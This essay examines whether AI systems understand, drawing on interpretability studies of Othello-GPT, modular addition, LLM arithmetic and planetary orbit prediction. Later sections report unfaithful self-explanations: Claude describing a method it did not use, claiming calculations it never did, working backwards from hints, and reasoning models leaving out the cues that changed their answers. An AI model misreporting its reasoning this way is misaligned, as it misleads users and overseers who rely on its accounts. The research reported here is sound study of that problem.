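Facts about the bridge require connections between features. If training strengthens the connection from the Golden Gate feature to a San Francisco feature, the network in effect stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. This is more flexible than LOOK-UP, because the fact is available however someone refers to the bridge. But the network still stores it as a single fact and doesn't derive it from anything.

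### A board inside a game-playing model

A better example of understanding the state of a world comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

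In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It never received the rules or saw a board, but it learned to predict legal moves. When the researchers removed from its training every game that began with the move C5, about a quarter of the possible games, it could still predict legal moves in those games.

To find out whether the model was keeping track of the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a separate, usually much smaller model that predicts something from a network's internal numbers, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and others then tried linear probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about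 to move or to the opponent, and these were almost perfect. The network had organised the board by whose turn it was, which makes sense because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal numbers so that the probe would read a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Li compares the model to a crow that listens at a window while two people call out their Othello moves, and then begins to call out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch laid out like the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

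The method worked even for boards that couldn't arise in a real game. Freeborn thinks this is hard to explain if the model had only memorised patterns in the lists. But the model seems to rely less on its board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts are good enough when few squares are left. Later researchers found that it uses many narrow rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

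### Information that is present but not used

A probe may be able to read information from a network that the network doesn't use. One reason is that the probe may compute the information itself. The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, since anyone who knows the rules can replay the game. A powerful enough probe could therefore learn to predict the board from the list alone, though nobody would say that the list represents the board. Researchers can guard against this by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where, as Freeborn notes, the Othello probes failed. A linear probe is also too simple to replay a game, so its success suggests that the network had already computed the board.

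Information can also go unused, like the formula in the box whose answers all come from LOOK-UP. Later parts of a network may make no use of information that a probe could easily read in an earlier part.

Intervention is the usual test, but it can't settle whether a system understands. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who asks why we should say that Othello-GPT understands the board when a climate model doesn't understand jet streams, even though researchers can identify them in its output without the model having a variable for them. They answer that the board is laid out simply inside the network, that the layout resembles the real grid, and that changing it changes the predicted moves. The last reason doesn't separate the two cases, since changing the winds in a climate model would change its forecast too. The simple layout is a better reason, though it shows only that the network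 represents the board more directly than the climate model represents jet streams.

A probe can often read several things from a network at once, but it can't tell which of them the network relies on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore test what a network carries over to a new task. They label every possible Othello board 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a small number of labelled games, and see how it labels others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that works from the board should give those sequences the same label. It should also not consistently give different boards the same label. A network that always answered 0 would meet the first requirement perfectly but fail the second completely, so they measure both over many random labellings.

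The networks didn't rely much on the board. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, so they could treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which showed that Othello-GPT used the board to predict legal moves. But a person who knows where the discs are can also say who is ahead or who holds the corners. The Othello evidence suggests that the model represents the board for the single purpose of predicting legal moves, which is less than people usually mean by understanding a position.

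### Adding on a circle

The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a very small network trained to do modular addition. Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 would be 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers this way. They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

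The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had stopped relying on memorised answers and was adding angles. It represents each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of the point's angle. For two angles A and B, it combines these using the identities

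cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Their cosines are 0 and −0.866, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The method never has to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

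To choose an answer, the network compares the result with every candidate. A candidate with angle C scores cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer. With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, too close to 1 to separate reliably. The network instead uses five circles, on which counting from 0 to 113 takes 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns. Any one of these circles can give a wrong answer a high score. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13, but the 14-turn circle gives 21 a score of 0.998 because the eight steps from 13 to 21 make almost exactly one turn. The 35-turn circle gives 21 a score of −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 13 totals 5, while 21 totals about 1.4 and 14 totals about −2.

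The network depends on this method. When the researchers removed what the five circles contributed to its final calculation, it did worse than random guessing. When they kept only that contribution, its error fell by half, so the rest of the calculation had been slightly harmful. They also found that the switch was less sudden than it looked. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The circular method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only as the network lost its memorised answers. At pass 9,000, Dr Decode could have found most of a general method in a network that would still have failed Dr Benchmark's tests.

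The training also included a penalty on large values, which favoured a compact method over thousands of memorised answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never switched from memorising to the compact method.

This network is a good counterexample to the idea that explanatory structure must resemble a person's. Almost nobody adds 9 and 5 by multiplying sines and cosines, but the trigonometric identities are true, and they explain why every answer is correct. The network also passes the compression test in spirit, since one method replaces a table of 12,769 answers. But its understanding is very narrow. Freeborn, who reproduced the switch with a slightly different network, sees no sign of a general grasp of arithmetic. The network cannot add on a clock with 114 hours or tell that 13 apples are more than 12.

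Later studies suggest that the method is common but not inevitable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different mechanisms when they changed the training settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that receives the numbers as pictures.

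Multiplication had seemed messier. Networks learned it, but they appeared to use every possible frequency, and researchers took this for a different and less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent mess came from how the networks had been analyzed. On a clock with seven hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 can therefore be done by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock. Once researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, the network's method again looks like addition on a circle. As with the Othello board, they found a simple structure only when they described the target in the right terms, so failing to find structure is fairly weak evidence that a network has none.

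### Arithmetic in large language models

LLMs learn arithmetic along with everything else that people write about, and they don't seem to learn a single compact method for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024: Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The models had to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step, without writing out any working.

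The researchers ran a prompt whose answer was 158 through the model and replaced the activity of one part with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted towards 38, that part mattered. The parts they identified in the smaller Llama model accounted for 96% of its performance on their measure. In that model's middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

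Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One becomes active in subtractions when the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind. No single neuron computes the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers between 140 and 160. Only 158 has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and say that it is neither a general algorithm nor memorisation.

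Their description is fair, but a bag of heuristics can contain some good mathematics. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92, while others compute that it ends in 5, or in 95. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. Whenever the estimate is off by less than five, the last digit is enough to correct it, and a person could use this method deliberately.

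Each of the five circles is also unreliable on its own, but it applies the same identity to every pair of numbers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is useless when the result is in the millions. The researchers found nothing in the models like column addition, which works for numbers of any size. Freeborn notes that LLMs fail at arithmetic more often as the numbers get larger. However, newer LLMs can often write out their working or run a program, and a study of one-step answers provides little evidence about how they do that.

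### An impossible Manhattan

An earlier team that included Keyon Vafa trained a model on directions through Manhattan. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* reports that the model's directions were accurate 99% of the time. The researchers then tried to draw the street map that these directions implied. The map included roads that don't exist, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes across the city's rectangular grid. Vafa says the model gave him one map when he turned right and a completely different one when he turned left.

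The model could do so well without a coherent map because a route requires only a suitable next turn at each corner. A passenger may know the way from home to her office and from the station to her gym without realising that both routes cross the same square. If a model similarly treats one corner as different places depending on the route leading to it, most of its routes can be right even though no map could fit them all.

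### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to physics in 2025. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. By Newton's law, this force is

F = GMm/r²

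where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already worked with something like this law should need only a few examples to predict the forces well.

The network predicted gravitational forces badly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions, and the result looked nothing like Newton's law. Different samples of the data also produced different formulas. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules for particular tasks rather than a single law of gravity.

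One could object that the test required something the network had no reason to learn. Kepler predicted the planets' positions very well without Newton's concept of force, and few people would say that he understood nothing about their orbits. The result is strong evidence against the claim that the network had discovered Newtonian mechanics, but weaker evidence about whether it had learned something like Kepler's ellipses, because someone could know those and still guess the forces badly. But Kepler's laws are the same for every planet, so a network that switches between rules for different data has also learned less than Kepler knew.

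*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with a model trained on 20 billion tokens and the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The paper treats the cause as an open question and looks for it in the network's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data.

Freeborn gives a small example of how much built-in assumptions can matter. He trained one network on some of Tycho Brahe's observations to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date. It captured real regularities, including the periods when Mars seems to move backwards, but it had no representation of the orbit. He built another version on the assumption that the planets follow ellipses around the Sun. It estimated the eccentricity of Mars's orbit (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096 and its period at 687.05 days, close to the modern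 figures of about 0.093 and 687 days. But much of the credit for this belongs to whoever first proposed elliptical orbits, as Freeborn more or less concedes.

### Whether many partial mechanisms amount to understanding

Freeborn thinks we should expect mixed results like these. According to his "fractured understanding hypothesis", deep learning systems often acquire some real understanding, but usually as a patchwork of pieces that each work locally rather than as a few principles that apply everywhere. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, many of them untidy. Because training proceeds by small improvements, it is likely to find a patchwork first. Once the patchwork predicts well, ordinary training does little to reorganise it. Modular addition was different because the penalty on large values kept pushing the network towards simpler solutions, and a simple rule existed.

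Freeborn distinguishes a patchwork from a unified model by asking whether success in one case is a reason to expect success in another. After the adding network's switch, a correct answer to 55 + 71 is a reason to expect a correct answer to 56 + 71, because the same method produces both. Before the switch, the network might have memorised one answer and not the other. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if its parts don't support one another, and Freeborn thinks that many networks are at least partly monstrous.

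This hypothesis explains how a system can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easier one, but almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit it. Its most useful part is Freeborn's prediction about when understanding should become more unified, because researchers can test it by changing the training. He also points out that much human understanding, such as knowing how to walk or speak a language, is patchy too.

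Beckmann and Queloz likewise describe LLMs as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare them to an enormous committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work separately. Other mechanisms can outweigh a good one. In one study they cite, researchers found a circuit in an LLM that correctly handles the logical form of an argument. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice it and override their first reaction, and that people look for fewer, more general principles. They conclude that LLMs contain mechanisms that amount to understanding, but that these don't justify trusting LLMs the way we trust a person who understands.

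A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that the whole system understands. Vafa told Harvard that the Manhattan model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan". On this view, understanding a city requires a single consistent map, and many partial maps that contradict one another don't approximate one. The objection is convincing for street grids and gravity, which are unified. It is less convincing for English spelling, which is a patchwork of rules and exceptions, so a system that represented it that way might be representing it accurately.

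A sceptic can't easily dismiss the adding network, because it produces all its answers with a single general method. But it is a poor guide to LLMs, which have far more to learn and more room to memorise. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. So at least some of an LLM's general abilities don't depend on memorised cases.

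If understanding comes in degrees and depends on what is being understood, a patchwork can amount to partial understanding when its pieces track real dependencies and together produce the answer. The Manhattan model would then understand something about many individual routes but very little about the layout of the city. Someone who asks an LLM about a drug dose needs to know whether that particular answer came from a general mechanism or a shortcut. She can't tell from the answer itself, though researchers can now trace the mechanisms behind some individual answers.

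## Whether a system's explanations match the causes

A doctor who gets a drug dose from an LLM can ask why the patient needs less of the drug, which is a question about kidneys, or how the model got the number, which is a question about the model. The model might correctly explain that failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly, even though its figure came from a shortcut that ignored the kidneys. Or it might accurately report that it applied a rule for kidney failure, even though the rule was wrong for this drug. The doctor would have to check the explanation about the patient against evidence from patients, and the self-explanation against what happened inside the model.

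### Tuning programs and training a network

Chacón Sartori asked Claude Opus 4.5 to improve two kinds of system and tested its explanations of them. In each round, the model was given measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting the system's performance, chose a change from a fixed list, and received the result.

One task was to speed up ten small numerical programs. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and Claude could choose among 12 ways of influencing the translation. For example, it could ask the compiler to "vectorize" a loop, so that one instruction handles several numbers at once. Claude saw how many instructions the processor completed per cycle, how often it wrongly predicted which instruction would come next, and how often it failed to find data in its cache, a small, fast store. These counts give only an indirect picture of the processor's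 activity.

The other task was to train a small image-recognition network with about 530,000 adjustable values. Claude could choose among 24 changes to the training settings, such as how far each step moves the values. Here it saw the network's error directly, along with the gradients, which set the direction and size of each adjustment.

An action succeeded if it improved the result. A hypothesis counted as correct if the measurements changed as it said they would.

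| Task | Successful actions | Hypotheses that matched the measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In the program task, Claude's changes often worked, but not for the reason it gave. Claude hypothesized that vectorizing jacobi-2d, a program that repeatedly updates a grid of numbers, would reduce cache misses. Over ten rounds the program became up to 1.27% faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so fewer cache misses can't explain the improvement. Chacón Sartori thinks the processor was probably fetching data earlier or running more instructions at once, but he measured neither.

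In the network task, Claude identified the problem correctly more often than it chose a fix that worked. In the third round, it said that switching to a simpler training method had made training unstable. The gradients had indeed spiked, and the error had become more variable. Claude then capped the size of the gradients (gradient clipping), but the network's error on images outside its training set rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

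Chacón Sartori suggests that when measurements reveal little, the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training text. Programmers have written about speeding up loops for decades, so these rules often work, even when the reason given for them is wrong for that program. Better measurements make it easier to diagnose the problem, but they don't show which fix will work. If he is right, tasks where measurements are moderately informative, such as tuning database queries, should show a difference that falls between the two he found.

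### Coherence, grounding and basing

From these results, Chacón Sartori concludes that a system understands only if it meets three conditions. Its reasoning must be consistent (coherence), its explanations must track the causes (grounding), and it must take the right actions because of the right explanations (basing). He thinks his data show that each condition is necessary, and he offers the three together as a reasonable candidate for what is sufficient. He then describes five profiles:

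| Profile | Coherence | Grounding | Basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine understanding | yes | yes | yes |
| Competent confabulation (the program task) | yes | no | no |
| Impotent diagnosis (the network task) | yes | yes | no |
| Tacit expertise | no | no | yes |
| Random or rote success | no | no | no |

A master craftsman with tacit expertise knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why. Chacón Sartori calls the LLM an "anti-craftsman" because it can always produce an explanation, whether or not the explanation has anything to do with what it did.

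The craftsman doesn't quite fit the table, though. If basing means acting on an explanation, she can't have it, because she has no explanation. Chacón Sartori says that the craftsman's actions flow reliably from her experience, which is a looser condition. But if experience can be the basis of an action, perhaps Claude's rules of thumb can be too, since it acquired them from a lot of text about what makes programs faster. In that case, the program task should get a "yes" for basing.

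The craftsman also doesn't understand her work by this standard. Strevens is more generous, since he doesn't require people to put what they understand into words.

### Two scores or a missing connection

The success rates don't measure how often Claude had both a correct hypothesis and a successful action in the same round. If both rates cover the same rounds, Claude got both right in somewhere between 13% and 41% of rounds in the program task, and between 50% and 60% in the network task.

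Even the exact overlap wouldn't settle whether Claude acted on its explanations. A doctor might diagnose 90% of her patients correctly and always treat the disease she has diagnosed, but see only 60% of her patients recover. Her scores are the same as Claude's in the network task, yet she bases every treatment on a diagnosis. Another doctor might prescribe out of habit, write down a diagnosis afterwards, and score 60% on both, even though her diagnoses have no effect on her treatments. So whether the two scores differ is only weak evidence of whether a system acts on its explanations.

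The gradient-clipping case looks like an example of basing. Claude said that the gradients were too large and chose a standard remedy for large gradients. It may likewise have chosen to vectorize jacobi-2d because it expected fewer cache misses. People often act on false explanations. A man who wrongly thinks his refrigerator stopped because someone unplugged it will try to plug it back in because of that explanation. Chacón Sartori could answer that by basing he means correct actions based on correct explanations. But then basing would require grounding, and the "no" under basing for the program task would simply follow from the "no" under grounding.

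Claude's diagnosis in that case may not have been grounded. When Claude said the gradients had spiked, it was partly repeating a measurement it had already seen. By Chacón Sartori's own definition, a grounded explanation should predict what the recommended change will do, but this change made the error worse. Some of the 90% may therefore reflect how easy it is to describe good measurements.

He acknowledges that a measurement can move in the predicted direction for an unrelated reason, and that a correctly identified mechanism may not show up in the few quantities he recorded. He puts the resulting uncertainty in the score at 10 to 15 points. He assumed coherence rather than measuring it, because the required format made Claude state its reasoning in every round, but a complete response can still contradict itself.

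The two tasks also differ in how many actions are available, how reliable the published advice is, and how strongly the settings affect one another. Chacón Sartori accepts that he can't show measurement quality caused the reversal. He suggests making the measurements worse within a single task, which would be a much better test.

The total difference between the tasks is 61 points, with a 95% interval from 33 to 91, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The network task ran for ten rounds, so if the percentages come from a single run, 60% and 90% are six and nine rounds out of ten. There was also no human comparison, and a programmer who had only the same three counts might also be wrong most of the time about why her program got faster.

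An appendix study of how many past rounds Claude should see makes the 72% harder to interpret. Claude's actions on the programs succeeded 33.3% of the time on average with five past rounds and 20% with ten. The paper doesn't explain why these figures are so much lower than 72%. If 33.3% were the right figure for the program task, actions would have succeeded less often than hypotheses matched (41%), and the reversal between the two tasks would disappear. On one program, success fell from 50% to zero when the history grew from five rounds to ten, while on another it rose from zero to 40%. Chacón Sartori infers that LLMs don't really learn from extended feedback, but results that vary this much could also be mostly noise.

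His more modest claim still holds. He says two tasks can show only that something is possible, and jacobi-2d does show that a model can improve a system while giving a sensible explanation that is wrong about the cause. Anyone who treats a good explanation as proof that a system knows why its advice works has to account for that case.

### Changing a reason to see whether the answer changes

The claim that Claude vectorized the loop *because* it expected fewer cache misses is causal, so a researcher can test it by intervening. Just before Claude chooses an action, the researcher could replace its hypothesis about cache misses with one about branch mispredictions. If Claude chose to vectorize the loop no matter which hypothesis it was given, the hypothesis would not be its reason.

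Chacón Sartori didn't do this, but other researchers have run similar tests on the working that an LLM writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used puzzles made of invented words. A puzzle might include these facts:

- The dax of Blick is Wug.
- The fep of Wug is Zib.
- The fep of Tov is Mip.

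When the model is asked for the fep of the dax of Blick, it first writes "Wug" and then answers "Zib". The researchers change "Wug" to "Tov" and let the model continue. If its answer depends on the written step, it should now answer "Mip", the fep of Tov. Checking for this particular answer is a stricter test than checking for any change, because the edit might change the answer just by confusing the model.

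In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, 88.2% of the edits produced the predicted answer. This figure could overstate how much the model normally relies on its written steps, since the model might follow an edited step just because it has read it. The researchers therefore also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity copied from a run in which the step had been "Tov". The answer then changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they copied the same activity to a random place. Changing the underlying fact in the question produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most one could expect.

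This model's answers therefore depended in large part on the steps it wrote down, at least on artificial puzzles. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the internal test's success rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step puzzles. As the puzzles got longer, the smaller model may increasingly have reached its answers in some way other than the one it wrote down.

An answer that follows an altered step isn't always a sign of good reasoning. The puzzle still states that the dax of Blick is Wug, so a careful reader would notice that "Tov" is wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) allows for this. In one of its examples, someone who has five apples buys three more, and the researchers change the working so that she buys seven and has 12. The model may carry the error through and answer 12, ignore the altered step and answer 8, or point out that the problem says three and correct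 the total.

Ignoring a mistaken step in its reasoning suggests that a model wasn't using the step, but correcting it doesn't, because a model that relies on its reasoning has good reason to check it. A test that counted only changed answers would wrongly imply that a careful model's reasoning played no part in its answer. Scores on such a test could fall simply because models got better at noticing mistakes.

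### How a model says it reached an answer

A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when the mathematics in it is correct. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9, writes down 5 and carries the 1. The researchers had found a different method inside the model, which combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Claude's account correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it appears to be false as a description of how Claude got the answer.

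Anthropic suggests that the two abilities come from different parts of the training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to find its own way to add numbers without writing anything down. If so, we have no reason to expect the explanation to describe the method. This is only one example, and the researchers acknowledge that their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions.

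The researchers also found a case in which the written working was accurate. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal activity included the step it had written down, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead to that answer. So a model's written working is genuine in some cases and not in others, which seems to depend partly on whether the model can do what the working describes.

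Researchers can also use hints to test a model's explanations of itself without looking inside it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B." When asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the hint, but sometimes switched to the Hohokam with it. If its written reasoning then mentioned only facts about the Hohokam, it had omitted the hint that changed its answer.

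When the professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, R1's explanation cited that influence 59% of the time. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length. The rate was only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without that training. When the cue was a black square marking the suggested answer, R1's explanations cited its influence only 25% of the time. When the cue was a user just asking "Are you sure?", every model's explanations cited its influence very rarely or never.

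Chua and Evans think the difference may come from what the training rewarded. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the working looked like. Developers of other models have often rewarded responses that people or another model rated highly, and a confident argument may be rated higher than an admission of following a professor. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses, it gave higher ratings to those that didn't admit to following the cue. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers couldn't examine the rewards developers had used.

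In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often, and the kind of hint mattered more than model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

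These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young used two methods, which gave averages of 69.7% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, they gave 68.3% and 98.9%. He measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while a team led by Yanda Chen had earlier reported 39% using less explicit hints. The percentages also differ between a model's working and its final answer. In a rough count of key words, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of its working and never in its answer. A user who sees only the answer may therefore get a much less accurate explanation of it than the working contains.

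### Whether models can detect their own states

A system's correct explanation of itself could come from general knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because its training taught it to say so. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. To test this, researchers add the pattern of activity for a concept directly to the model's internal numbers and ask the model whether it notices anything. Some models could sometimes report these changes accurately.

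Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows a model monitoring itself. In the original experiment, altered internal states were also unusual, so a model could do well by reporting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but no one directly altered its internal activity. Four models often reported these cases as tampering, even when the researchers had explained the difference. The researchers compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large. Such a program would often be right, but few people would say it was examining itself.

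The newest experiment answers part of this objection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten words or word fragments and changed the internal activity at one position or at none. The text was the same each time, and the model had to name the changed position or say "none". Three models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random changes of the same size did not produce accurate reports. When there was no change, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

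The researchers then found a small group of components that affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two others that helped select the position. When they redirected those others towards a different position, the models tended to report that position instead. So the reports depend on internal states, in the same sense that an answer can depend on a written step.

But the researchers had chosen the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials, so the scores don't show how well models would do with an arbitrary concept. Zou and colleagues also count detecting an unusual internal state as introspection if the model's report meets their other conditions, while Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. Higher scores wouldn't resolve that part of the disagreement, because it is about what "introspection" should mean.

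Noticing a change that someone else has made is also very different from knowing how one added two numbers. Singh and colleagues discuss a study that comes closer, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices by giving randomly selected weights to different features. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, but they may have stored this information during training and recalled it without observing themselves making a choice.

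Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that changing a model's internal state changed the number it gave when asked to rate that state, but that asking also disturbed the state. Models seem to have some access to what happens inside them, but not enough to justify trusting their self-explanations without checking.

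### People confabulate too

In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and when asked, almost all denied that its position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about why people do things. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why Claude describes carrying the 1 when asked how it added two numbers.

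In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, a result known as choice blindness.

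Understanding shouldn't require accurate self-explanation, because people so often invent their reasons that such a standard could leave nobody understanding anything. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but this doesn't cast doubt on whether they understood stockings. A doctor may understand kidneys very well even if she says a blood test first made her suspect kidney failure when it was really the patient's swollen ankles. Similarly, Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't show that it fails to understand addition, and how it actually adds is better evidence of whether it does.

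The objection doesn't help with jacobi-2d, where Claude was wrong about the program. A programmer who believed that the program ran faster because of fewer cache misses wouldn't have understood the speedup either. People often make such mistakes, as Keil's work on bicycles and helicopters suggests, and when they do, we normally conclude that they understand less than they thought.

Basing is harder to classify, because it concerns what goes on inside the system but doesn't require the system to report it. One condition for the doctor to have reduced the dose because she diagnosed kidney failure is that she would have given the full dose if she had found the kidneys healthy. She can meet this condition without thinking about it. Choice blindness is a bigger problem for basing than for understanding in general, since a reason that someone gives for a choice she didn't make can't have produced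 the choice. But people hardly need reasons to prefer one face to another, whereas someone who calculates a dose on paper does need her working, and changing a number in it would usually change the dose. For both people and machines, it is more reasonable to ask how often actions depend on stated reasons, and in which tasks, than to demand that they always do.

Understanding also may not always require successful action. An astronomer may understand why stars explode, or a neurologist why a disease is fatal, without being able to change it. Chacón Sartori would answer that the neurologist knows she can't cure the disease, while Claude proposed gradient clipping as confidently as anything else. It is fair to criticise Claude for not recognising its limits, but that doesn't show it failed to understand a correct diagnosis.

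Accurate self-explanation matters more when someone needs to know why a system made a particular decision. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to assess loan applications, and the LLM rejects a woman's application. It might explain very well what makes borrowers likely to default, but she wants to know what counted against her. A loan officer could also give her a sincere but mistaken reason, which suggests checking both explanations rather than trusting the model's. Checking the model is easier because the bank can resubmit the same application with only the postcode changed and see whether the decision changes, whereas a loan officer will remember having seen it before.

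## Whether competence holds beyond familiar cases

A system can give correct answers and sound explanations in every familiar case and still fail on a new one. It can also fail to notice that the case is new, which is often worse. A doctor who mistakes a rare disease for flu, for example, will send the patient home instead of to a specialist.

LLMs handle many new cases. Keyon Vafa told Harvard that they can correctly answer a question about balancing a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot on grass, which presumably wasn't in their training text. But it is hard to tell from a limited number of such successes which other cases a model will get right.

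### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can use a few questions to find out whether someone understands what a haiku is, even though there are more possible haiku than anyone could read. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake on every haiku, so one well-chosen question reveals it.

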